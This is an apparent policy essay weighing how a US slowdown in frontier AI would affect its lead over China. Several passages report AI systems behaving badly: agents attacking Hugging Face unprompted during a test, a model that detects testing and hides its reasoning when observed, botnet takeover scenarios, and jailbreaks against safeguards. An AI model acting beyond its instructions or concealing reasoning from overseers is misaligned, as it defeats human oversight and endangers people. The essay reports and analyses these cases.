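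In robotics, China's advantage is manufacturing. Unitree says it made more than 5,000 humanoid robots in 2025, and suppliers of batteries, sensors and motors are nearby. But Chan thinks American companies lead in self-driving cars and in the AI models that control robots. Researchers at Harvard Kennedy School say that clumsy hands hold back humanoid robots, but that the more fundamental problem is models that do not understand the physical world well enough. Better models would help China sell robots, though those sales would do little to improve its language models.

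These strengths could still matter to a decision about a pause. Qian describes a common worry that the United States is good only at the frontier, so slowing down there would give up its one advantage. But a halt in training would not necessarily slow American adoption. It could even speed adoption up, because companies could use the freed compute to make existing models cheaper or easier to get.

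### How China might respond to a US slowdown

If Beijing mainly wants AI throughout the economy, an American pause gives it little reason to change course. If it secretly wants AGI, or comes to want it, the pause would be an opportunity. Fear of losing control of AI could also lead Beijing to slow down.

| Chinese response | Most likely if | Early signs |
|---|---|---|
| Slows down | Beijing fears losing control of AI, or feels secure enough to regulate it | Limits on training or on AI that improves itself |
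| Keeps its pace | Beijing stays focused on adoption and developers stay short of chips | Flagship models arrive at the usual intervals |
| Speeds up | Beijing decides that AGI is close and would be decisive | One developer gets a large share of the country's chips, or the best models stop being open-weight |

Some evidence suggests that Beijing could choose to slow down. In June 2026 Premier Li Qiang warned of "risks of losing control of technology", according to The Standard's *China premier urges AI governance to avoid 'losing control'*. In September a Chinese standards body said AI was showing a tendency towards recursive self-improvement and that its speed and direction might exceed human control. The country's internet regulator guided the drafting of that statement. Neither statement set a limit on AI development.

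*China's AI Policy at the Crossroads* (Singer and Sheehan, 2025) finds that Beijing puts growth first when it feels technologically vulnerable and tightens control when it feels strong. China would still be behind at the start of a US pause, so if that pattern held, Beijing would regulate lightly at first and more strictly as Chinese models caught up. But the controls the paper describes are largely ideological, and censoring a chatbot's answers need not slow the research behind it. Singer and Sheehan also caution that China's technological confidence has risen while its economy has weakened, which makes Beijing's next move harder to predict.

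The case for expecting China to accelerate rests on what the state could do. In its five-year plan, the state promises "extraordinary measures" to lead in AI and other technologies, according to MIT FutureTech's *China intensifies push to become world leader in tech and AI* (2026). The defence publisher Janes reports that the plan also prioritises "intelligentised" warfare, which involves AI and autonomous weapons. A top security official, Chen Yixin, has warned that AI in hostile hands could threaten China's political system. The commerce ministry has discussed restricting exports of model weights, according to Trivium China, so some officials already treat models as strategic assets. ChinaTalk's *Kimi and Xi* includes full nationalisation among its three scenarios for Chinese AI.

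A US pause might change China's plans. If Washington stopped US companies because it believed they were close to building uncontrollable AI, Chinese leaders could conclude that the technology was much nearer than they had thought. That might frighten them into stopping too, or convince them to try to build it first.

China's reaction to the American slowdowns of 2026 is only a weak test. Amodei's September essay called for both slowing AI progress and keeping advanced chips from China. The state newspaper Global Times called it a "Cold War playbook", according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026). China Daily called the American executives' proposals a "coordinated play" to preserve US dominance, according to The Business Times' *Chinese state media dismisses ‘self-serving’ AI slowdown call*. The Korea Times' *Beijing bristles at AI executive's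 'fearmongering' about China* (2026) reports that the foreign ministry condemned "fearmongering".

By December, Amodei and Altman were saying that their companies had slowed internal development in recent months. Gong Ke, who heads a Chinese institute for AI strategy, replied at a forum in Hong Kong that evidence and market forces should set the pace, not powerful figures with vested interests, according to The Free Press Journal. He also wanted companies to be required to report AI incidents. In the reported reactions, no one offered to slow down in return or called for taking advantage of the slowdown.

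That fits the prediction that China would keep its pace, but the American slowdowns were short, voluntary and hard to verify from outside. Some Chinese commentators did not believe in them. Global Times' *GT Economic Investigates* (2026) argued that the same companies were still accelerating in computing power and new models. A law that visibly stopped American training for a year would be a much stronger test.

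If the United States halted for up to a year, Chinese developers would most likely carry on as fast as their chips allowed, though with fewer new American models to learn from. Beijing would be more likely to step in if the halt lasted longer and Chinese models approached the frontier. It could no longer count on H200s, but it could reassign chips already in use. An eighth of the compute available to Chinese developers would equal the whole Hong Kong shipment. Much of that compute would have to come from companies such as Alibaba and Tencent, which use those chips to serve the customers AI Plus is meant to reach.

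## What would the United States lose if China drew level?

If China's best models merely matched America's, the United States would lose the months it now gets to fix its software before Chinese models can attack it, and American AI companies would probably have to charge less. The country probably wouldn't lose its military or economic standing for that reason alone. A Chinese lead of a year or more could be far worse, especially if AI were speeding up weapons research by then.

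American officials rarely say which of these they have in mind. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent called China surpassing the United States the "biggest risk" of AI, according to an article that Senator Jim Banks (2026) posted on his website. President Trump has said "whoever wins AI wins", according to a Reuters report cited in *AI slow down* (Kumari, 2026).

### Parity, a narrow lead and a large one

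At parity, both countries' best models would reach each new level of ability at about the same time. A narrow Chinese lead would put the United States a few months behind, as China is today, and a large lead would put it a year or more behind.

Evidence that China is close behind supports a forecast of parity, or perhaps a narrow Chinese lead, but many of the harms people warn of would require a large lead. Amodei writes that Chinese projects with a lead could "militarily dominate democracies", for example with AI-driven drones. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, replies that this depends on which abilities the lead covers, how large it is and how long it lasts. A higher score on a general AI index would not by itself mean that China could defeat another country's air defences.

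Anthropic's paper on 2028 compares an American lead of 12 to 24 months with a "neck-and-neck" contest, in which Chinese models are only a few months behind. Today's gap of about six and a half months is already close to the second scenario. Most of the harm the paper describes would therefore come from failing to widen the lead to at least 12 months, and only some from losing the current lead.

Even if China matched America's models, it would have far fewer chips to run them on. If the United States kept five times as much compute as China, it could run about five times as many copies of an equally good model for research, business or war.

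### What a few months could be worth in war

Both sides of the dispute agree that the contest has no finish line. Prasad and Welch, in *AI Race*, a ChinaTalk essay from the time of GPT-4, compare it to the naval race between Britain and Germany before the First World War. Either navy could later overtake the other, but the weaker one was vulnerable for as long as it was behind. The United States therefore has to stay ahead the whole time.

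*The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026) concludes instead that a temporary lead brings little benefit unless the leader uses it to conquer its rival, destroy its ability to do AI research or threaten it into permanent submission. The paper argues that new weapons have always spread to rivals able to build them, and that AI methods spread faster because competitors can copy them from papers, products and former employees. It concedes that the United States has kept its lead in stealth aircraft for decades, because that lead depends on manufacturing skills that are hard to copy.

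Anthropic argues that a few months could matter because a government could field a new ability in targeting or drone swarm coordination within weeks. It also says the Chinese military already uses DeepSeek models to coordinate unmanned vehicles. Fielding within weeks is plausible for a software update to existing drones. But new drones also need minerals, factories and trained units, as Bauschard points out, and an AI model can't supply those in weeks.

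Many military jobs may not need the best model. *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* (Cheung, 2026) describes a Chinese military team that distilled GPT-3.5, a 2022 model, into smaller ones that summarised computer code almost as well. The work appeared in a journal, which doesn't prove that any unit uses it, and such papers come out a year or two after the experiments. But it fits the view of Aaron Estes, a former defence official quoted in The Cipher Brief's *The AI Race Won't Be Won by the Best Model*, that what matters changes once models are "good enough". The military that adopts AI fastest could then gain more than the one with the best model.

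Prasad and Welch also cite the Second World War, when American factories made two-thirds of everything the Allies needed to fight. They expect AI to give a country similar industrial strength. The example is awkward for their argument because it suggests that manufacturing wins long wars, and China is now the larger manufacturer. But it does suggest a better reason to fear parity. If the United States relies on superior software to make up for having fewer factories, it would no longer be able to do so once China's software was as good.

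Prasad and Welch's last military argument is that China might attack Taiwan while it could if its leaders believed it had drawn level but would soon fall behind again. They call this "temporal claustrophobia", and one of their examples is Japan's decision to attack the United States in 1941, when it expected its dependence on America to keep growing.

But a growing American lead could put the same pressure on China. In a report Bauschard cites, FP Analytics warns that Beijing might move against Taiwan or disrupt American AI work if it thought American companies were close to AGI. Leaders feel this pressure when they expect their position to get worse, whether they are level or behind. A stable American lead would avoid it, and so might stable parity.

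### Hacking, when the follower publishes its models

A lead of months is most clearly valuable in hacking. In April 2026, Anthropic gave selected organisations access to Mythos Preview, a model that can find software vulnerabilities and combine them into attacks without human help. Firefox's developers used it to fix almost 20 times as many security bugs in a month as in an average month of 2025. Six months at that pace would equal about ten years of fixes at the 2025 rate, although the bugs that are easy to find would presumably run out before then.

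If a Chinese company had built such a model first, the Chinese government could have used it to get into American power grids or telephone networks while their operators had nothing comparable to defend them with. In Stanford FSI's *Anthropic, OpenAI, and the New Frontier of Artificial Intelligence in National Security*, Tarun Chhabra of Anthropic says that six to nine months of superior hacking ability "really matters".

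Intruders who break into a network during a short lead can stay there after the lead ends, which weakens Arbel and Tokson's claim that temporary leads bring little benefit. *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) adds that a country might enter a confrontation without knowing that its systems were already compromised.

The lead also gives defenders about six months, by 80,000 Hours' estimate, before Chinese models have the same ability. Most leading Chinese developers publish their best models, so criminals and small states could then get it too.

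Safeguards do little to prevent this. When CAISI applied a common trick for getting around them, DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for American models. That model dates from 2025, but Kimi K3's safeguards also failed to stop it from attempting attacks in this summer's government tests. Even good safeguards would not solve the problem, because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to remove them.

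Publication changes what each kind of lead is worth:

| Situation | If China publishes its best models | If China keeps them private |
|---|---|---|
| China six months behind | Defenders with the best American models get about six months before anyone can download a model as good | Defenders get the same six months, but then mainly face the Chinese state |
| Parity | Defenders and attackers get each new ability together | Each government can attack with abilities the other also has for defence |
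| China six months ahead | Americans can download the models too, so China's advantage lasts only until publication | The Chinese state has up to six months to attack before American defenders catch up |

The worst case in the table for US rivalry with the Chinese state is a Chinese lead in private models. A hospital worried about criminals could be worse off if China only drew level but published its models, which criminals could also use. Anthropic says Chinese companies are already starting to keep their best models private, which would reduce the risk to hospitals but increase the risk to the US military.

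The head start helps only organizations that install software fixes promptly. An attacker can study a published fix to learn what was wrong, then attack everyone who has not installed it. A power company that takes a year to update its software gains little from a six-month American lead. The United States could reduce its losses from parity by getting such companies to update faster, regardless of how frontier AI developed.

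### Whose economy, and whose profits?

The largest economic fear is that the first country to get transformative AI would grow so much faster that the other could never catch up. Prasad and Welch suggest that the gap in GDP could widen exponentially. For that to happen, the difference in growth rates would have to last. Suppose AI adds five percentage points to annual growth and China gets it six months before the United States. China's economy would gain about 2.5% on America's, and the gap would stop widening once American companies had the same technology. It would keep widening if China stayed ahead and each new model raised growth further, but China would then have a large or growing lead.

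American AI companies have more to lose from parity than the American economy does. Arbel and Tokson argue that customers can leave an AI company more easily than they can leave a social network, where their friends give them a reason to stay. If a Chinese model were as good and cheaper, many customers would switch, and OpenAI and Anthropic would have less money for chips and research. But the customers who switched would save money, and if the model were open-weight, American companies could run it in American data centres.

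The loss of revenue could still weaken the country's position over time. Arbel and Tokson compare a lead in AI to a lead in any other competitive industry, which governments value but don't give up ordinary safety rules to protect. The comparison is less convincing if AI stops being an ordinary industry.

### Rules, norms and repression

Anthropic warns that China could shape the rules for AI, and its concern is mainly about repression. Authoritarian governments have always needed large numbers of people to watch and punish everyone else. Those people can refuse, but AI could do their work without them. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official, adds in a discussion published by the Carnegie Endowment that if China dominated the world's AI systems, its models would carry "CCP (Chinese Communist Party) characteristics" into other countries.

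It is less clear that an American lead at the frontier would prevent either. Cheung reports that engineers at a Chinese state company have distilled security models to fit on the processors inside street cameras, where they can pick out faces in a crowd in poor light. China can build this kind of surveillance with small models and sell it abroad. In Anthropic's own bad scenario, China wins customers with cheaper, slightly weaker models running in data centres built by Huawei and Alibaba. Cheaper American models might do more to prevent that than an extra six months of lead at the frontier.

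*AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* objects that authoritarianism describes how a country treats its own people and does not make it a threat to others. It notes that Amodei himself thinks the Chinese people are the most likely to suffer. This is a fair objection to the claim that parity would endanger American freedom, but it leaves out the surveillance technology that China already exports to other autocrats.

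Parity could also weaken AI testing and regulation in the United States. Anthropic expects companies in a close contest to release models faster with less testing, and governments to avoid regulation for fear of falling behind. A larger lead would give both more time to be careful, but it would make AI safer only if they used some of that time, which people who want to preserve the lead at any cost would never do. Arbel and Tokson think that talk of a race is enough to create this pressure, since each country sees the other's investment as a threat and responds by investing more.

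### Could a lead become permanent?

The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the term "decisive strategic advantage" for a technological superiority large enough to allow "complete world domination". In a post written at the research group Convergence Analysis, Mateusz notes that people who want the United States to race often rely on this idea without using the term. If being first could bring such an advantage, even a narrow Chinese lead might become permanent.

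Being much stronger would not be enough, since the United States was much stronger than its opponents in Vietnam and Afghanistan and still failed to impose its will. *Superintelligence Strategy* by Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (*Superintelligence Strategy* (2025)) distinguishes weapons that would let a country subdue others without touching their nuclear deterrent from a "strategic monopoly", which would overcome the deterrent as well. A narrow lead would bring a strategic monopoly only if all of the following were true:

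- AI that can overcome nuclear deterrence is possible.
- A lead of months is long enough to build and use it.
- The rival cannot respond in time.
- The leader controls the system.

If each of these has a 50% chance of being true, assuming the ones before it are true, the chance that all four are true is about 6%. At 80% each, it is about 41%.

To disarm a nuclear rival, the country leading in AI would have to destroy or disable nearly all of the rival's nuclear weapons before they could be fired. AI might help by locating submarines or hacking the systems that relay launch orders. Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) takes this possibility seriously. Arbel and Tokson doubt it, because many American, Russian and Chinese nuclear systems are not connected to networks that a hacker could reach. Nobody has built AI that can disarm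 a nuclear power, so the evidence is mostly reasoning about what a much more capable AI might invent.

*The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) quotes the former OpenAI researcher Leopold Aschenbrenner, who thinks a lead of "mere months" could be decisive during a rapid intelligence explosion, when months might separate human-level AI from something far beyond it. At the current pace, a few months would not make that much difference. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) points out that a country with very advanced AI might easily defeat one using today's models and still have no decisive advantage over one whose models are only slightly worse. Even with a brilliant design for finding submarines, a country would need time to build the sensors and put them in the sea.

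A rival that had fallen behind in AI could not rebuild its defences quickly. The United States, for example, began building its first Columbia-class submarine in 2020 and expects to finish it in 2031 (*Preserving security in a world with powerful AI*, 2025). But a frightened government could use the weapons it already has. It might sabotage or bomb the leader's data centres, and *Demonstrating Restraint* (2026) warns that it might even risk nuclear war if it thought its survival was at stake. It could also let computers order a nuclear launch if its leaders were killed, as the Soviet Union's "dead hand" system was meant to make possible.

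The leading country would also have to be willing to act. Mateusz observes that the United States did not attack Moscow in the 1950s, when it had far more nuclear weapons than the Soviet Union. That is somewhat reassuring about America, but it is little evidence of what a future Chinese government would do. Frelinger and Mueller (2026), of the research organisation RAND, suggest preparing for either case by making American AI infrastructure harder to disrupt and developing defences against AI-enabled weapons, so that the country could withstand a rival getting AGI first.

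### If nobody controls the winner

The case for getting a decisive advantage first fails if the leader cannot control the system. An AI able to defeat a nuclear power could also defeat the government that built it. Arbel and Tokson call building superintelligence before anyone can make it safe "collective suicide with extra steps". A more powerful system would be more dangerous to build without control, so any reason to think the advantage would be decisive is also a reason not to build the system yet.

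In July 2026, a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked the company Hugging Face during a test, though nobody had told them to. Amodei wrote in September that within six to 12 months, a more capable but equally misaligned swarm might take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers. He thinks an extra year or two of safety work could greatly reduce such risks.

Amodei says Chinese projects would run the same risk of AI escaping control as American ones, and that China could dominate others if it avoided this. So Bauschard is not quite fair to accuse him of contradicting himself by fearing that AI will escape control in America while assuming that it would obey the Chinese government. But the more likely AI is to escape control, the less likely China is to gain power from it. If rushed AI had a 75% chance of escaping control wherever it was built, a Chinese project that won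 the race would have at most a 25% chance of giving Beijing power over anyone. An escape from a Chinese lab would be just as dangerous for Americans as one from an American lab.

A country can also harm itself badly with AI that never escapes control. In his Nonzero essay, Robert Wright imagines mass unemployment and large numbers of convincing bots inflaming America's political divisions while China watches and learns from its mistakes. He finds this more plausible than a Chinese invasion or a Chinese attempt to cripple the American economy, which buys so much of what China makes. His argument was stronger in 2023, when China seemed to be holding back. Chinese open-weight models can now power the same bots, so American caution alone would not prevent them.

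How to weigh a Chinese lead against a loss of control depends on how bad each would be and how much caution changes the odds. Caution is worth it if

*fall in the chance of AI takeover > d × rise in the chance of Chinese dominance*,

where *d* is how bad Chinese dominance would be as a fraction of how bad a takeover would be. The takeover could come from AI built in any country, so American caution counts for less if China builds the dangerous system anyway.

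| Fall in the chance of takeover | *d* | Largest rise in the chance of Chinese dominance worth accepting |
|---|---|---|
| 35 percentage points | 1 | 35 points |
| 35 points | 0.5 | 70 points |
| 5 points | 0.5 | 10 points |
| 1 point | 0.5 | 2 points |

The 35 points come from the AI Futures Project's example, in which a strict safety regime cuts the risk of takeover from 75% to 40%. The value of *d* is a moral judgement. People would survive Chinese dominance, and might one day escape it, while an AI takeover could kill everyone. But *d* would be higher if AI made repression permanent.

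Parity, or a narrow Chinese lead without a decisive advantage, would have a much lower *d* than Chinese dominance. If it were 0.05, a one-point fall in the risk of takeover would justify a 20-point rise in the chance of parity. If someone judged a pause that risked only parity using the *d* for dominance, they would therefore reject far too many pauses. Prasad and Welch argue for competing unless existential safety concerns become "overwhelming", but by this arithmetic much weaker concerns could justify caution.

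## How much of its lead would the United States lose by slowing down?

Safety tests and reporting requirements like those now proposed would shorten the US lead by a few days, and holding finished models back for longer would probably not shorten it at all. Limits on compute or on AI-run research would shorten it by months. A year-long halt could erase most or all of it. ChinaTalk ranked such measures similarly in December 2026. It concluded that slowing down is more compatible with staying ahead than many people think, so the United States could regulate without first reaching an agreement with China.

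ChinaTalk starts from a lag of six to seven months between released American and Chinese models. The lag would be 13 to 14 months if Chinese developers could not follow American ones. ChinaTalk adds about two months for models that American companies have built but not yet released.

The top American labs' 16-fold advantage in compute amounts to four doublings. If that advantage is worth 13 months of lead, as the Institute for Progress (IFP) estimates, each doubling is worth 3.25 months. Anything that halves American compute therefore shortens the lead by about 3.25 months, which makes it possible to compare very different policies.

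### Safety tests and reports

Anthropic's proposed rules for the largest developers are typical of current demands. According to the news site The Decoder, developers would have to publish a safety framework, release a risk report at least every six months, report serious security incidents within 15 days and hire an independent evaluator. California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act also focus on disclosure and testing.

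Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, estimates that such rules add about 1% to the cost of training a model. He starts with METR and Apollo Research, two non-profits that test models for dangerous abilities, and puts their budgets at $5 million and $15 million a year. A company would pay higher salaries, so he allows $25 million. He expects GPT-6 to cost at least $25 billion to train, so testing would add about 0.1%. People at AI companies told him that complexity, staff and delay would matter more than the tests, and suggested a figure ten times higher, or about 1%.

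Alexander adds perhaps another 1% for the next round of demands, such as outside audits and chips that report their location. If training costs 2% more in total, a tenfold American advantage in compute becomes about 9.8-fold. At 3.25 months per doubling, the United States would lose about three days of its lead.

The estimate is weakest on delay. If a company has to stop training for two weeks to wait for a test result, it loses two weeks even if the test is cheap. Companies can avoid most of this by testing one model while they develop the next. Alexander also considers a case in which he is wrong by a factor of ten and there are ten such rules. Training would then cost twice as much, and the United States would lose 3.25 months. His conclusion holds for the rules people are proposing now, but not for every rule that might be called a safety measure.

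Alexander compares the time lost to safety rules with the time lost by selling chips to China. IFP calculated that one proposal to allow advanced chip exports would cut the American compute advantage from 10–30x to about 2x. A drop from 10x to 2x would shorten the lead by seven or eight months, about 80 times the loss from the safety rules. Alexander points out that David Sacks opposed safety regulation as a threat to the American lead while working to loosen the chip controls. This suggests that Sacks was worrying about the smaller of the two losses, though it doesn't show that he is wrong about regulation.

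Some safety rules might even protect the lead. SB 53, for example, makes companies report how they secure unreleased model weights against theft.

Sacks has a stronger case when he complains about obstacles to building data centres, as he did in remarks reported by Wccftech, a technology news site. If such obstacles left American companies with a fifth less compute, the lead would shrink by about a month. In *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy*, Fist, Khan and colleagues also worry that a public backlash against AI could lead to broad bans on new data centres if the government does not prepare more targeted measures first.

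### Holding finished models back

Suppose American companies had to wait six months longer than they do now to release each new model publicly, but could keep developing the next ones. Their internal models would improve as fast as before, while Chinese developers would have to wait six months longer for new models to copy. ChinaTalk assumes in its example that following American companies is worth about six months of progress to Chinese developers.

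The effect on the lead depends on how much the wait slows China down:

| | Lag between released models | Lead including unreleased American models |
|---|---|---|
| Today | 6.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Six-month delay, China does not slow at all | 0.5 months | 8.5 months |
| Six-month delay, China loses six months of progress | 6.5 months | 14.5 months |

Even if China did not slow down, the United States would keep its true lead, but China's public models would look almost as good as America's. People who judge the race by public models would conclude that the United States had lost its lead because of regulation, and they might persuade Congress to end the delay.

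Slowing down would also leave American companies with less to sell for six months, and over time that could reduce the money they have for chips. ChinaTalk expects them to lose revenue but doubts that it would necessarily go to Chinese companies. One reason to agree is that Chinese companies lack the chips to serve many more customers, as Moonshot found when it launched Kimi K3.

An access ban can also do political damage. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals, including its own foreign employees, from using Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Anthropic complied by switching both models off for every customer. Hendrix (2026) reports in *Alex Stamos on Why the US Should Lift Its Fable and Mythos Export Ban* that the order alarmed foreign governments, which wondered how far they could rely on American AI. A predictable delay that applied to every company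 would probably do less damage than a sudden order.

A release delay does little about dangers inside the companies, which is its main weakness. Developers could still use an unreleased model to build its successor, and agents could escape from a test. But a delay keeps dangerous abilities from the public for longer while giving up little of the US lead. It also gives defenders a head start if selected organisations get the model early, as they did with Mythos Preview.

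### Limiting compute or AI-run research

ChinaTalk draws on pacing proposals from AI Futures Project, Anton Leicht of the Carnegie Endowment and Avi Parrack of the research group Forethought. It treats limits on companies' research inputs, such as compute or the use of AI, as the most representative kind. It expects these limits to shrink the US lead but probably not eliminate it.

If a law halved the compute that American companies could use for training, their compute advantage would fall from 16-fold (four doublings) to eightfold (three), and a 13-month lead would shrink to 9.75 months. However, the 13-month figure assumes that Chinese companies don't distil American models. IFP estimates that distillation halves that lead.

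| American advantage in training compute | Lead without distillation | Lead with distillation |
|---|---|---|
| 16 to 1 | 13 months | 6.5 months |
| 8 to 1 | 9.75 months | 3.25 months |
| 4 to 1 | 6.5 months | None |

Halving compute would cut the US lead by 3.25 months in either column, which is a quarter of the lead in one and half of it in the other. The true loss may be smaller than the figure in the last column, because slower American progress would give Chinese developers fewer advances to copy.

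Stricter limits could use up the entire lead. One AI Futures Project proposal would let companies spend only about 5% of their compute on making models more capable. Pretraining and post-training together take about 62% of OpenAI and Anthropic's compute, according to the SemiAnalysis estimate that Qian cites. Going from 62% to 5% is a more than 12-fold cut and would set the United States back nearly 12 months. ChinaTalk's reassuring conclusion therefore applies to moderate limits. Under the toughest proposals, the United States would keep its lead only if Chinese progress also slowed a good deal.

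The loss also depends on whether the limit grows over time. A company that must give up half its compute but can keep adding chips falls behind its old path once, by 3.25 months, and then advances at its old speed. If the law froze compute instead, further progress would come only from better methods. On the assumptions used earlier, where methods triple what each chip can do every year and compute grows about fivefold, progress would fall to roughly 40% of its old speed. A seven-month lead would then last about a year if China advanced at the old American pace.

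AI Futures Project's other proposal would make companies wait perhaps nine months before using a new AI model in their research. The American frontier gains about ten Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) points in nine months. If each point makes researchers about 9% more productive, as Cunningham and colleagues estimate, American researchers would be about 2.5 times less productive than with the newest models. Progress would slow by much less, because chips also limit it. Based on estimates by Redwood Research and AI Futures Project of how productivity affects progress, American progress would continue at two-thirds to three-quarters of the speed it would have without the wait. Over a year, the United States would lose three to four months of its lead if China continued at full speed.

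If a rule barred American companies from using new models in their own research for nine months but let them release those models immediately, Chinese researchers could use better American models than the companies' own researchers could. Delaying releases too would reduce this problem, and ChinaTalk notes that the two kinds of measure can be combined.

Limits of this kind are also hard to define. Lambert argues in *ModelTalk* (Schneider, Lambert and Sun) that nobody can measure the frontier, though he still prefers pacing to a pause. Amodei concedes that companies might game limits on inputs, according to *Who gets to set AI's speed?* in The New Indian Express. A company could, for instance, label capability research as safety research. If only the honest companies slowed down, the United States might lose less of its lead than these estimates suggest, but it would also gain less safety.

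Fist, Khan and colleagues would delay any slowdown until it was necessary. The government would first decide at what point automated research becomes severely dangerous. If companies passed that point, it would give them incentives to move resources from the riskiest research to safety work or to wider use of existing models. How much of its lead the United States lost would depend on how much research this stopped. They are not certain that the benefits of pacing research this way would outweigh the downsides.

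### Stopping altogether

The table shows what would remain of a seven-month lead after one year. It measures progress in months at the old American pace.

| American pace | China at full pace | China at three-quarters pace | China at half pace |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 1 month left | 4 months left | 7 months left |
| Full halt | China 5 months ahead | China 2 months ahead | 1 month left |

At half pace, American companies would make six months of progress in a year. If China made 12 months of progress in that time, the US lead would fall from seven months to one. If China slowed to three-quarters of its old pace, it would make nine months of progress and the lead would fall to four months.

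China's pace therefore matters as much as America's, and China sustains much of that pace by following American developers. If the United States halted completely, Chinese developers could still copy the last American models, but they would gain less from copying as they caught up. IFP's figures suggest that without copying, China would reach today's American level in about 13 months. This assumes that Chinese compute alone puts China 13 months behind, and that its compute and methods improve as fast as America's have. AI Futures Project's estimate is similar, at about a year. The November chip rule makes it harder for China to improve that fast.

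The entries that put China ahead are the most doubtful, because Chinese developers would have to discover what comes next for themselves, with far fewer chips for experiments. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, the blogger thezvi thinks the American lead is larger than Amodei suggests, because catching up does not mean China could push the frontier very far.

American companies would also keep receiving chips during a halt on training. They could use these chips to serve customers, and would have much more compute when training resumed than when it stopped. With their first new models, they could quickly regain some of the lead they had lost. This advantage would shrink if investors became less willing to fund data centres for companies that could not improve their models.

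A halt of many years would be different because China's chip shortage may not last. The Straits Times' *US chip restrictions cast shadow over Chinese AI labs* reports that the restrictions could make China's move to domestic chips harder to reverse. In the meantime, Chinese companies may find other chips. Hindustan Times' *America’s new chip controls will hit China’s AI industry hard* mentions renting them through middlemen in Japan or Kazakhstan.

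Opponents of a pause are most clearly right about a long halt by the United States alone. Alexander expects China to solve its chip shortage in the 2030s and accepts that worries about safety rules helping China would then be more relevant. If the American compute advantage fell from 16-fold to fourfold before training resumed, the United States would lose two doublings, or 6.5 months, on top of the time it spent paused.

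### Why Washington opposes slowing down

President Trump opposes both pacing and binding AI rules. The New Indian Express reports that in the days after Amodei's first essay, Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that if China took the lead, "nothing else would matter". But Sputnik's *US AI Slow Down Tug-Of-War Designed to Contain China* (2026), a Russian state media article relaying Reuters, reports that Bessent also wants AI labs held accountable for what they create. House Speaker Mike Johnson thinks the companies can regulate themselves.

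Sacks gave the clearest argument against slowing down. 80,000 Hours quotes him as saying that the United States was only six to nine months ahead, "so really, every month counts". If each month of lead is valuable, giving up three or four for a compute limit is a large loss. By the same reasoning, a few days for safety tests seems a small loss.

Slowing down has drawbacks unrelated to China. Fist and Khan warn in *Should we "pace" AI self-improvement?* that it could delay cures for diseases and abundant robotic labour. But Semafor's *View* argues that existing models could drive years of innovation and growth even if frontier development stopped today.

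An AI company that holds back for a week gives its rivals time to win its customers, investors and best researchers, as Rodriguez (2026) points out in *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own*. In 2025 OpenAI wrote into its safety framework that it might relax its requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without comparable protections. A law that applied to every American company would remove most of this pressure, leaving only competition from abroad.

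Opponents also worry that researchers would move to China. Qian cites a study of 100 Chinese-born AI researchers who worked at American institutions in 2019, and 87 of them still did in 2025. She adds that leading Chinese labs pay about an eighth of what American ones do and have less compute for trying out ideas. But she also lists the chance to see progress at the frontier as an attraction of American labs, and a full halt would take that away. Under milder measures American companies would keep it, and Chinese labs that lose rented chips may have trouble keeping their own staff.

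A pause could also outlast its purpose. A bill normally needs 60 votes in the Senate to overcome a filibuster, so repealing a pause could be as hard as enacting it, even after companies had solved the problem that justified it. Congress could reduce this risk by setting an expiry date or stating what companies must show before they can resume.

A strict law is unlikely for now. Wiblin reports in *A plan for how the new Congress saves us from AI disaster* that Democrats will have at least 250 House seats and 56 Senate seats. Overriding a veto takes 290 House votes and 67 Senate votes, so even a united party would need about 40 Republican representatives and 11 Republican senators. But four in five Americans want the government to keep AI safety rules even if they slow development.

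### What happened when companies slowed down in 2026

OpenAI paused its largest training run for a few weeks in 2026 after finding that its new model, Astra, was extremely good at hacking. A Commerce Department order in June took Anthropic's top models offline for several weeks. By December, the chief executives of both companies had said they had slowed internal development.

China did not overtake the United States during these months, and the gap may have grown. In late November, Ahmed reported that the leading American model, Claude Fable 5.2, scored 65 on Artificial Analysis's index, while the best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 47. These scores don't show that the United States can slow down without losing any of its lead, because the November chip rule and new defences against distillation were hindering Chinese developers at the same time. Artificial Analysis had also recently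 changed its tests in a way that moved Chinese models slightly further behind.

The pauses were also too small to have a measurable effect on the lead. If every frontier lab in the US had stopped for three weeks while China continued at full pace, the lead would have shrunk by about 0.7 months, but the uncertainty in Kimi K3's score alone spans about four months. In fact, OpenAI paused only one training run while its competitors carried on, and Anthropic's June shutdown mainly affected customers. If OpenAI and Anthropic dominate the frontier, as Alberto argues in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, a longer pause by both would be far more informative.

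The OpenAI pause shows that a company can stop and restart a very large training run without collapsing. It is weaker evidence that short pauses are useful. Rodriguez reports that outside testers found Astra could detect about half the time that it was being tested, and that it wrote down much less of its reasoning when told that someone was reading it. The testers told OpenAI that they could not determine whether the model was safe, and OpenAI released it anyway.

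### How far ahead is far enough?

Amodei argues that the size of the American lead limits how much democracies can slow down, and he hopes to gain an extra year or two for safety work before AI reaches critical levels of ability. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that researchers could use the time well with today's models.

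Suppose the critical level is 12 months away at the old pace. At half pace, American companies would reach it in 24 months, which gives Amodei his extra year. If China kept its full pace, a seven-month US lead, measured in months of progress at the old pace, would by then be a five-month deficit. If China slowed to three-quarters pace, the United States would still be one month ahead. For a second extra year, American companies would have to slow to a third of the old pace, and China would end up eight months ahead even at three-quarters pace.

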